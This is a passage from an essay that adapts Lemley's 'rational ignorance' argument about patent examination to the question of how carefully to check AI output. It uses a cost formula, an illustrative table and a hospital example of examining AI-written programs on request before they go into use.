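Other critics doubt that courts will correct the office's mistakes. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), argued that patent owners often have much stronger incentives than challengers. A tackle company that spent a million dollars to defeat the lure patent would also free all its rivals to sell lit lures, while the patent's owner would lose its whole monopoly. Some bad patents will survive because no single company finds it worthwhile to fight them.

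Duffy (2019) approaches the question from administrative law, which expects government agencies to make reasoned decisions. On that view, a patent office can't justify knowing little about what it approves just because doing so saves money. An applicant who is refused a patent, or a competitor who has to respect one, is entitled to a decision that someone has thought about.

### Output that takes effect at once

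Lemley's reasoning can help decide how carefully to check AI output. Suppose a thorough check costs *c* more than a quick one and has a probability *q* of catching an error that the quick check would miss. Let *u* be the share of outputs that anyone uses in a way where such an error matters, and *H* the average harm before someone corrects it, including the cost of correction. The thorough check is worth its cost if

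*c* < *q* × *u* × *H*.

The table uses invented values, with a thorough check that costs $20 and catches an extra error in 2 percent of outputs.

| AI output | Share used (*u*) | Harm per error (*H*) | Harm avoided per check | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design sketches, most of which nobody uses | 5% | $10,000 | $10 | No |
| Code that goes live on approval | 100% | $10,000 | $200 | Yes |
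| The same code, if software detects and reverses errors within a minute | 100% | $500 | $10 | No |

The sketches resemble patents as Lemley saw them. For code that goes live on approval, *u* is 100 percent, so the main reason for cheap examination disappears. As the third row shows, a quick check may still be enough for output that takes effect at once if a mistake is easy to notice and undo.

Many mistakes can't be reversed by a later decision, such as when an AI agent sends confidential records to the wrong person or deletes the only copy of a file. For the dose program, *H* could include a child's life. Correcting a mistake also requires someone who knows about the harm and can act on it. A company sued over a bad patent knows about it, but a patient who gets a slightly wrong dose may never find out, and neither may the hospital. The same error in a widely used model could affect thousands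 of hospitals before anyone has traced the first case. The average harm is then a poor guide to the worst case, which may be the one that matters.

Nobody can thoroughly check every patent application or every piece of AI output, though. Lemley points out that it would be absurd to give every application the equivalent of a full trial, with perhaps a thousand hours of examination. His essay suggests a compromise based on the Japanese system of the time, in which the office examined an application only on request, and the owner couldn't enforce the patent without an examination. The office could then spend more time on the inventions that mattered.

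A hospital could treat AI-written programs the same way. The AI could write a hundred programs with only a quick check on each, and the hospital would examine a program thoroughly before connecting it to patients' records. This only works if there is a step between producing something and using it, which an agent that acts as it goes may not have. The hospital's software would also have to block unexamined programs automatically. The Japanese office didn't need to rely on applicants to say which patents were important, because an owner who skipped the examination had nothing to enforce.
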